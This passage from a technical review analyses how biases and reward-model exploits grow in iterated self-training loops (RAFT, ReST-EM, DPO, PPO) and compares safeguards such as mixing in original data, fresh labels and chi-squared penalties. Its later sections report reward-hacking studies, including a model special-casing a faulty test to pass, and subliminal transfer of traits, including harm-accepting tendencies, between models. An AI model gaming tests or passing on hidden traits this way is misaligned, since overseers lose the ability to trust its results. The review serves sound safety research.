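The researchers describe imitation as lossy. Each fresh model learns the trait from a limited sample of its predecessor's text, and whatever it misses is absent from the next model's training text. If each copy retained 90 percent of a trait's strength, about 35 percent would remain after ten cycles. Traits lasted longer when each cycle used more text, which fits this account.

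Continual DPO trains the model to be more like its predecessor and less like the initial model, so a trait that is stronger in the predecessor grows with each cycle. The trait also grew reliably when the rejected responses came from two cycles earlier instead of from the initial model. Growth only requires the trait to be stronger in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones.

Without this contrast, starting from the latest model was not enough to cause growth. The researchers found no significant amplification when they trained a single model continuously on its own documents. In repeated runs that kept the first model fixed, hopelessness grew in 20 of the 30 runs that restarted each cycle and in 16 of the 30 that continued from the latest model.

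These results are consistent with the theory of reweighting, which predicts that the trait won't grow when every response has equal weight. They don't show what happens when a reward model gives higher scores to responses with the trait.

In the reinforcement learning experiment in *Alignment Tampering*, each iteration restarted from the initial model, yet the share of biased responses still rose rapidly toward 100 percent in the early iterations. Restarting doesn't prevent amplification if the reward model favors the bias strongly enough to produce it within a single run. The bias grew more slowly in later iterations because it had become less common in the preference data.

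### When the selector favors the wrong responses

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, study a loop in which some of the people choosing responses want to damage the model. Suppose that a fraction $\phi$ of the choices follow a hostile reward $\tilde r$ and the rest follow the users' true reward $r^*$. If each choice is among very many responses, one exact round changes the average of $e^{r^*}$ by

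$$(1-\phi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r^*})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r^*}]} \;+\; \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e^{r^*},\,e^{\tilde r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

The first term is never negative. The second depends on whether the hostile choices tend to agree with what users want. If the covariance is positive, the model improves despite the interference, but if it is negative, improvement is no longer guaranteed. Wei and Zhang's main lemma gives upper and lower bounds of this form for any number of options.

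Hostile choosers can reverse progress even when they make a minority of the choices. Suppose $e^{r^*}$ is 3 for half of the responses and 1 for the other half. If the hostile choosers have opposite preferences of equal strength, quality falls only if they make more than half of the choices. But if they favor the worse responses by 19 to 1, quality falls once they make more than about 36 percent of the choices.

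In reward-weighted training, the reward model determines every choice, so $\phi$ is 1 and only the covariance term remains, as in the earlier result for exponential weights.

Wei and Zhang tested the theory on image generators, with simulated users who liked airplanes best and trucks least, and ranked the other eight classes in between. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images and trained on 25,000 selected ones. With accurate preference labels, it produced more and more airplanes. When Wei and Zhang reversed the 20 percent of labels that would do the most damage, it came to produce mainly the least-liked classes. Reversing 20 percent at random did much less harm. The average reward rose slightly at first and then fluctuated.

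The pattern of the errors therefore mattered more than their number. An ordinary reward model's errors fall between these cases, because they are partly systematic but nobody chose them to do the most damage.

### When models train on each other's output

Selection by an accurate reward can also backfire if the model learns from another model's output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* analyzes two models that train repeatedly on a mixture of real data, generated data and curated data, some of it from the other model. Let $J$ be one model's average reward once training has settled, and let $\lambda$ be the share of curated data in its training set. The main theorem is

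$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \lambda} = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\,\big\langle \nabla J,\; S\,v \big\rangle$$

Here $\nabla J$ is the direction of parameter change that raises the reward fastest, and $v$ is the direction in which the curated data push the model's parameters. The matrix $S$ describes how the model responds to that push, including feedback through the other model. More curation helps if the resulting change, $Sv$, points at least partly in the direction of $\nabla J$. $Sv$ can point toward lower reward even if $v$ points toward higher reward.

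For example, suppose curation makes a model's text 1 unit more accurate and 1 unit less detailed, and the reward measures only accuracy. A second model learns from this text and makes mistakes because of the missing detail. If the first model then trains on the second model's text and loses 1.5 units of accuracy, the net effect of curation is a loss of 0.5 units of accuracy.

Such a reversal occurred in an experiment with image generators. Images were selected with an automatic color score, for warm tones in one model and cool tones in the other. Adding curated data for the warm model raised its reward when at most 30 percent of its generated data came from the other model. When the share was larger, adding curated data lowered its reward.

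No reversal appeared when two copies of a language model with half a billion parameters, one for summarizing long articles and one for paraphrasing short texts, trained entirely on each other's data. Their rewards on their own tasks barely changed, probably because each model had trained on texts of the wrong length for its task. The theorem gives developers a reason to be careful with text from other models, but it doesn't apply when a model trains only on its own responses.

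### What decides between growth and fading

A simple model of one bias shows how these findings fit together. Suppose that biased responses are rare and that selection multiplies their odds by $g$, which is the average weight of biased responses divided by the average weight of the others. It is above 1 exactly when the bias is positively correlated with the weight. A share $f$ of the training data is fresh text without the bias, and training closes a fraction $a$ of the gap between the starting model and the data. If every round restarts from an initial model that doesn't have the bias, each round multiplies the share of biased responses by about

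$$a\,(1-f)\,g$$

If every round continues from the latest model, the factor is

$$1 - a + a\,(1-f)\,g$$

The bias grows if the factor is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The table uses $a = 0.6$.

| Selection | Fresh data | Factor when restarting | Factor when continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, $g = 1$ | None | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Slightly against the bias, $g = 0.8$ | None | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Mildly for the bias, $g = 1.5$ | None | 0.90 | 1.30 |
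| Mildly for the bias, $g = 1.5$ | 50% | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Strongly for the bias, $g = 2$ | None | 1.20 | 1.60 |

The first row matches the usual result of repeated imitation, in which traits fade or stay level. The third resembles the DPO experiments, where the result depended on the starting point, although a contrastive loss works differently from a weight. In the last row, the bias grows even with restarts, as it did in the early iterations of the reinforcement learning test. It eventually levels off at 20 percent of responses with restarts but approaches 100 percent without them.

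How far $g$ rises above 1 depends on the reward model and the weighting rule. If a bias adds half a point to the score, exponential weights multiply its odds by 1.65 per round with $\beta = 1$, but by only 1.11 with $\beta = 5$.

The starting point matters only if training is incomplete. If the model fits the weighted data exactly, $a$ is 1 and the two factors are equal. Restarting from the initial model therefore does less to slow the growth of a bias in reward-weighted training when each round trains the model more thoroughly. Restarting also can't remove a bias that the initial model already has. If 1 percent of the initial model's responses are biased, the share settles at about 3.5 percent under the mild selection in the third row.

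The role of fresh data is clearest in image experiments. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, simulated users who choose among generated images and whose tastes slowly shift toward what the model shows them. Airplanes started at about 10 percent of the generator's output. When users initially preferred airplanes and the generator trained only on chosen images, that share rose to more than 95 percent after 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. When real images made up 90 percent of each training set, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases. With half real images, four of the less-liked classes ended at 6 to 8 percent each instead of 10.

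Wei and colleagues prove that enough fresh data leads to the same stable outcome from any starting point. But because the proof uses worst-case limits, for choices as sharp as those in the experiment it applies only if no more than about one image in ten billion is generated. The experiment is therefore a better guide to how much fresh data is needed.

Adding fresh data keeps the model close to the distribution of that data, but it doesn't correct the selector. When Wei and Zhang added real images to the loop with reversed labels, the class proportions moved toward those of the real images rather than toward what users preferred.

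In RAFT, each round continues from the latest model, trains on no fresh human text, and keeps the best of up to 32 responses. If the reward model always scores responses with a rare habit higher, choosing the best of 32 makes that habit nearly 32 times as common in the training data as in the model's output. Even if training closed only a tenth of the gap between the two rates, the habit would become about four times as common in each round at first. The stray emoji in the early version of RAFT were such a habit. ReST keeps the original human translations in its dataset, which slows this growth as long as enough of them still pass the filter.

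## Which safeguards reduce the exploitation that remains?

The safeguards with the best support are collecting fresh labels for the reward model and setting a firm limit on density ratios. Mixing original data into every round provides such a limit, but only when selected responses make up a small part of the training set. Restarting from the base model probably helps reward-weighted training less than it helps PPO. Reading the selected responses catches only some exploits, and a few can't be detected from the text by any reader.

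### Mixing in original data

Ferbach and colleagues analyzed a loop in which each round trains on a mixture of fixed reference data and curated samples from the latest model. The reference data can be real data or samples from the starting model. Let $\lambda$ be the number of curated samples per reference sample, so that $\lambda = 1$ means half of each. With exact fitting, the next model is

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,p_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,p_t\,H_t$$

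where $H_t$ is the selection factor for a choice among $K$ samples, which is always below $K$. If the loop starts from $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$, then after any number of rounds

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) \le -\log\big(1-\lambda(K-1)\big)$$

The same reasoning limits the density ratio. Suppose that no response is more than $M$ times as likely under $p_t$ as under $p_{\text{ref}}$. After another round, the ratio is at most $(1+\lambda K M)/(1+\lambda)$. This bound equals $M$ when $M = 1/(1-\lambda(K-1))$, so the ratio never exceeds that value. The result depends on the selection method only through its ceiling $K$, so it also covers filters and best-of-$n$.

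The condition on $\lambda$ is strict because curated data must make up less than $1/K$ of the training set, which is 25 percent for a choice among four and about 3 percent for best-of-32. The table uses the earlier example in which 1 percent of responses are bad, the reward model scores them highest, and a filter keeps the top 10 percent.

| Curated share of training data | Limit on the density ratio | Bad share after many rounds |
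|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 | 1.9% |
| 20% | None | 20.8% |
| 50% | None | 50.5% |
| 100% | None | 100% |

The reference data still help even where the theorem no longer applies, because bad responses can fill only the curated part of the training set.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the reward still rises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r] \ge \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[e^r] + \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^3}\cdot\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_{\text{ref}}}(e^r)}{e^{r_{\max}}}$$

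The guaranteed gain is small. In the earlier example with $K=4$ and values of $e^r$ split between 1 and 3, a single round without reference data adds at least 0.25. With 20 percent curated data, the guaranteed gain is about 0.03 however long the loop runs. This is a lower bound, so the actual gain may be larger.

In practice, the loop seems to tolerate more curated data than the theorem allows. The image experiment that kept the classes roughly equal used one curated image for every two real ones, a mixture that the KL bound covers only for two-way choices. Its average reward rose and then leveled off. In tests on simple two-dimensional data, the loop remained stable when half the data was curated, a proportion the bound never covers. However, mixing in real data does not correct the reward model's errors.

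### Retraining the reward model on fresh labels

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested a remedy that does address those errors. They ran four rounds of training on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for a chat assistant. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model picked the better one. The researchers trained a new proxy reward model on these choices, with 70 million parameters in most runs, and then used PPO to train a 410-million-parameter policy against that proxy.

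In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 and ended up negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence if each round restarted the policy from the supervised model. Training the reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200.

Pooling also gives the reward model four times as many comparisons by the last round. When Wolf and colleagues drew a fixed-size sample from all the rounds, the result was only slightly better than using the newest comparisons alone. Most of pooling's advantage therefore seems to come from the amount of data, though the maximum attainable gain rises very slowly with more preference data.

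Combining old and new reward models worked less well than pooling the data. With 70 million parameters, averaging the models' scores did no better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

Some overoptimization persisted under every design, and the improvements shrank after the third round. The distributions of proxy and gold scores also moved apart again at high KL divergence, which average scores did not fully show.

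The policy step was PPO, so any benefit for reward-weighted training is an inference, though a reasonable one. Better scores lead to better weights, and a resampling loop already produces the responses that people would need to label. But labeling responses at random can catch an exploit late. In the example with six habits that the reward model overrates, 1 response in 445 has all six after the first round. A set of 1,000 labeled pairs would contain four or five such responses, perhaps too few to improve the reward model much. After another round it would contain about 260, but by then the exploit would already be common. Labeling the most heavily weighted responses first should shorten the delay.

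The labels in this experiment were also guaranteed to be correct, because the gold model that supplied them defined quality. If human raters favor long answers, a new reward model trained on fresh ratings will learn the same preference.

### Correcting the reward model without new labels

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old ones. A reward model of limited size can't match human preferences everywhere, and ordinary training fits it to responses from the starting policy $\pi_1$. They refit it for the current policy $\pi_i$ by giving each labeled pair the weight

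$$w(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

With unlimited data, this yields the best reward model of its kind for responses from $\pi_i$, but when data is limited, the bound on the model's excess error grows in proportion to the largest weight.

This problem is serious after strong selection. Suppose that $\pi_1$ also generated the responses for reward-weighted training, and that the new policy exactly matches the output of a top-10-percent filter. Only about 1 labeled pair in 100 has two responses that pass the filter, and each of those pairs gets a weight of 100. A set of 1,000 comparisons then leaves only about 10 that count.

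Ackermann and colleagues avoid such extremes by heavily flattening the weights. In their language-model experiments, they raise each weight to the power 0.001 and separately limit large weights. With the exponent alone, a pair that has become a million times as likely counts only 1.4 percent more than a pair whose probability hasn't changed.

The complete method still outperformed ordinary PPO on summaries of Reddit posts. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9 percent of the time, as scored by a gold reward model. The figure rose to 71.4 percent with two training stages and a corrected reward model for the second, and to 73.6 percent with three stages.

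However, the method also changes the KL penalty, which in each new stage measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a test with one run per variant, PPO scored 59.6 percent. Changing only the KL reference raised this to 67.5 percent, and the full two-stage method reached 68.6 percent. So nearly all of the two-stage gain came without correcting the reward model. The three-stage version reached 71.7 percent, so the correction may matter more with more stages, but one run per variant is too few to tell.

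Reweighting old comparisons also adds no information about responses unlike any that people have labeled, so it can't reveal an exploit that appears in none of those comparisons.

### Restarting from the base model

ReST-EM, a later variant of ReST, generates responses with the latest model but fine-tunes the original base model on them in every round, which keeps parameter changes from accumulating across rounds. For instance, if a model has lost variety through long training, the next round doesn't start from its parameters.

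Restarting from a fresh copy of the base model can still carry exploits forward, because the copy trains on the latest model's responses. If half of those responses contain an exploit and the filter favors the ones that do, the copy will learn it. Restarts mostly stopped traits from growing in the DPO experiments described earlier, but no reward model was favoring those traits.

Wolf and colleagues found that restarting each round from the supervised model was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round had trouble recovering once they had overoptimized, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues link this to a loss of randomness in the policy's output after prolonged training. They also tried starting each round from a point between the previous round's initial and final parameters. This gave steady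 improvement on average, but runs that had overoptimized badly did not recover.

This evidence probably overstates what restarts can do for reward-weighted training. Under PPO, a restarted policy trains on its own responses. Its predecessor's responses are used only to train the reward model, with labels that mark the exploits as bad. In ReST-EM, the restarted policy trains on its predecessor's responses, so it can learn the exploits from them.

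Continuing from the latest policy can bring further improvement, as it did in most experiments by Ackermann and colleagues. They used a KL coefficient of 0.05, while Wolf and colleagues used 0.0001. These values aren't directly comparable because the reward scales differ, but a stronger KL penalty within each round may keep a continued policy from deteriorating.

### Penalizing large density ratios

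*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* gives the most developed theory of how to set such a restraint. Huang and colleagues show that adding a $\chi^2$ penalty lowers the largest possible density ratio from roughly $e^{R/\beta}$ to roughly $1 + R/\beta$, where $R$ is the range of rewards. For $R = 5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, this maximum falls from about 22,000 to about 11.

One of their examples shows why the difference matters. A prompt has four possible responses, and the preference dataset contains $n$ comparisons:

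- A safe response has a true reward of 0.5 and makes up half of the reference model's output.
- Two rare responses each have probability $1/2n$. One has a true reward of 1 and the other of 0.
- A common but worthless response makes up the rest.

There is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the comparisons, in which case the fitted reward model may confuse the two and give the worthless one a score of 1. For $n = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the KL-penalized optimum then puts almost all its probability on that response. Adding the $\chi^2$ penalty reduces that probability to about 0.24 percent, and the safe response gets nearly all the rest. Raising $\beta$ to 0.1 is enough to make the KL penalty work in this case, but Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which it fails for every value of $\beta$.

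The $\chi$PO algorithm makes one change to the DPO loss, replacing $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is the density ratio between the trained model and the reference. For a response that has become 100 times as likely, $\log z$ is 4.6 and $z + \log z$ is 104.6. The model therefore needs to move much less from the reference to represent the same preference.

The coverage guarantee compares the trained model $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi^*$. Let $J$ be the average true reward, and let $C^{\pi^*}$ be the coverage of $\pi^*$, its average density ratio to the reference model. With a suitable $\beta$ and probability at least $1-\delta$,

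$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training chooses among and $c$ depends on the range of rewards. The trained model can compete with any policy whose responses the data cover well. Matching a policy with $C^{\pi^*} = 4$ takes about four times as many comparisons as matching one with $C^{\pi^*} = 1$. The reference model itself has a value of 1, so with enough data the result is never much worse than the starting point. Guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered policy that training could produce.

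The guarantee is more useful for comparing methods than for predicting results. The constant $c$ grows at least as fast as $e^{2R}$, which is about 22,000 for $R = 5$, and the best $\beta$ depends on quantities that developers don't know. The theorem also assumes that people's choices follow the true reward, so it protects against errors from having too few comparisons but not against raters' biases, such as a preference for longer responses.

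Huang and colleagues tested $\chi$PO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged how often its summaries beat a baseline.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | $\chi$PO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods perform almost equally well when each uses its best setting. The $\chi^2$ term mainly helps when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak. Even with this term, $\chi$PO lost more than 8 points between one and four training passes at the higher $\beta$.

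These experiments used a contrastive loss, but reward-weighted training can apply the same idea by using the linear weights of pessimistic selection. Over several rounds, however, the limit is measured from each round's new model $p_t$. To measure it from the starting model $p_0$ instead, developers would have to multiply each weight by $p_0(y \mid x)/p_t(y \mid x)$, so a response that earlier rounds had made 10 times as likely would get a tenth of the weight. These ratios vary enormously for long responses, which would make the estimates noisy.

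*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) instead criticizes divergence penalties for keeping the model close to its starting point even where data are plentiful and the reward model is probably reliable. Its proposed method restrains the model only where data are scarce, so it should sacrifice less improvement for the same protection.

### Inspecting the selected data

Dong and colleagues argued that developers can catch reward hacking in RAFT by reading the responses it selects. This should work for a visible exploit, such as stray emoji, if it is common enough. Someone who reads 100 randomly chosen responses has a 63 percent chance of seeing an exploit that occurs in 1 percent of all selected responses, but only a 10 percent chance if it occurs in 0.1 percent.

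The person reading the responses must also apply judgment that the reward model lacks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies training in which an automatic checker labels answers as right or wrong. Even with the complete record of prompts, responses and labels, it is impossible to tell which answers the checker wrongly accepted, because the same record is consistent with different sets of correct answers. Monitoring the scores automatically therefore can't replace an independent assessment of the responses.

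Even accurately assessing every answer may not be enough to prevent exploitation. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test case. A program could pass every test only by treating that case specially, which counted as a hack. With a system prompt that encouraged hacking, the model hacked in 28 percent of its answers. The researchers then drew 10 answers per problem, kept honest ones, and removed the remaining hacks using a language-model judge and manual checks. They fine-tuned the model on the 146 answers left, without the encouragement in the prompt.

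The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. Hacking became less common when the researchers left the encouragement in the training prompt.

Although the answers were clean, about half of the reasoning traces behind them mentioned the test cases, and 32 percent stated an intention to pass the tests. In one trace, the task was to write a program that returns the smallest of three numbers. The model identified a test that expected the wrong result, discussed a workaround, and then wrote the correct program. Training reinforced this reasoning along with the answers.

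A reader who checked the reasoning could have noticed this, so the experiment is evidence against inspecting only final answers. The result also depended on changing the prompt between generation and training, which RAFT doesn't do. Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

Other experiments passed traits between models through text that would look harmless to readers, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the best-known case, by Cloud and colleagues (2025). A model told to love owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second copy of the model trained on them. The copy then named owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, even though a filter had removed any reference to the trait. Models with broadly harmful tendencies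 passed those on in the same way.

Gisler and colleagues repeated the test with ordinary sentences. A GPT-4.1 nano model told to love dolphins paraphrased 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals. A judge model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the trait. After training on the remaining paraphrases, a fresh copy of the model chose dolphins 19 points more often than a copy trained on neutral paraphrases. The effect was 11 points for eagles, 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not significant for owls. Training on paraphrases of sentences that insulted dolphins still produced an 18-point increase.

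In these experiments the teacher and the student were copies of the same model, as in ReST-EM. There, a fresh copy of the base model trains on responses from the latest model, which has acquired some habits. The fresh copy could therefore pick up those habits despite the restart, and a careful reading of the data might not reveal them.

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) found a similar effect between different models, with a trait more relevant to safety. They trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and smaller student models trained only on the correct answers from one version or the other. The researchers then gave the students workplace scenarios in which reaching a goal would put people at risk. A 7-billion-parameter student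 avoided the harmful option 59 percent of the time after learning from the more cautious teacher and 31 percent of the time after learning from the other.

A substantial part of the effect came from the about 2 percent of token positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Excluding these positions from training reduced the gap between students by 29 percent in one model and 59 percent in another. Transfer was weaker from a Mistral teacher, and willingness to comply with harmful requests showed no consistent pattern.

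In another test, the students wrote all of the training text themselves and a teacher only scored it. Students scored by the harm-accepting teacher still became less cautious than those scored by the harm-avoiding one, so the teachers' tendencies reached the students through scoring alone. However, the scoring compared token probabilities, which gave far more detailed feedback than a reward model does.

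A filter can also introduce bias through what it removes. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) raises the possibility that a trait is passed on through the selection of prompts that survive filtering. Every remaining example could then pass inspection while the dataset as a whole transmits the trait. The evidence for this is inconclusive, but the image generator whose class proportions drifted apart had the same kind of problem. Comparing the selected and unselected data by topic, length and style would catch some cases that reading single responses misses.

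It is unclear how often subliminal learning would occur in ordinary training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they updated the whole model instead of a small set of added parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a preference for wolves rose from 9 percent to 50 percent when the prompt matched the one used in training, but only to about 13 percent with no system prompt. If their explanation is right, RAFT would have been protected because it updated the whole model. But they studied traits passed on through number sequences, and their explanation may not cover ordinary text. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) adds that larger datasets can make hidden traits easier for a student model to pick up, so a small pilot run might look safer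 than the full one.

Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model generated the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. In a resampling loop, developers could test the latest model before each round, using prompts unlike those in the training set, and discard the new responses if it fails.
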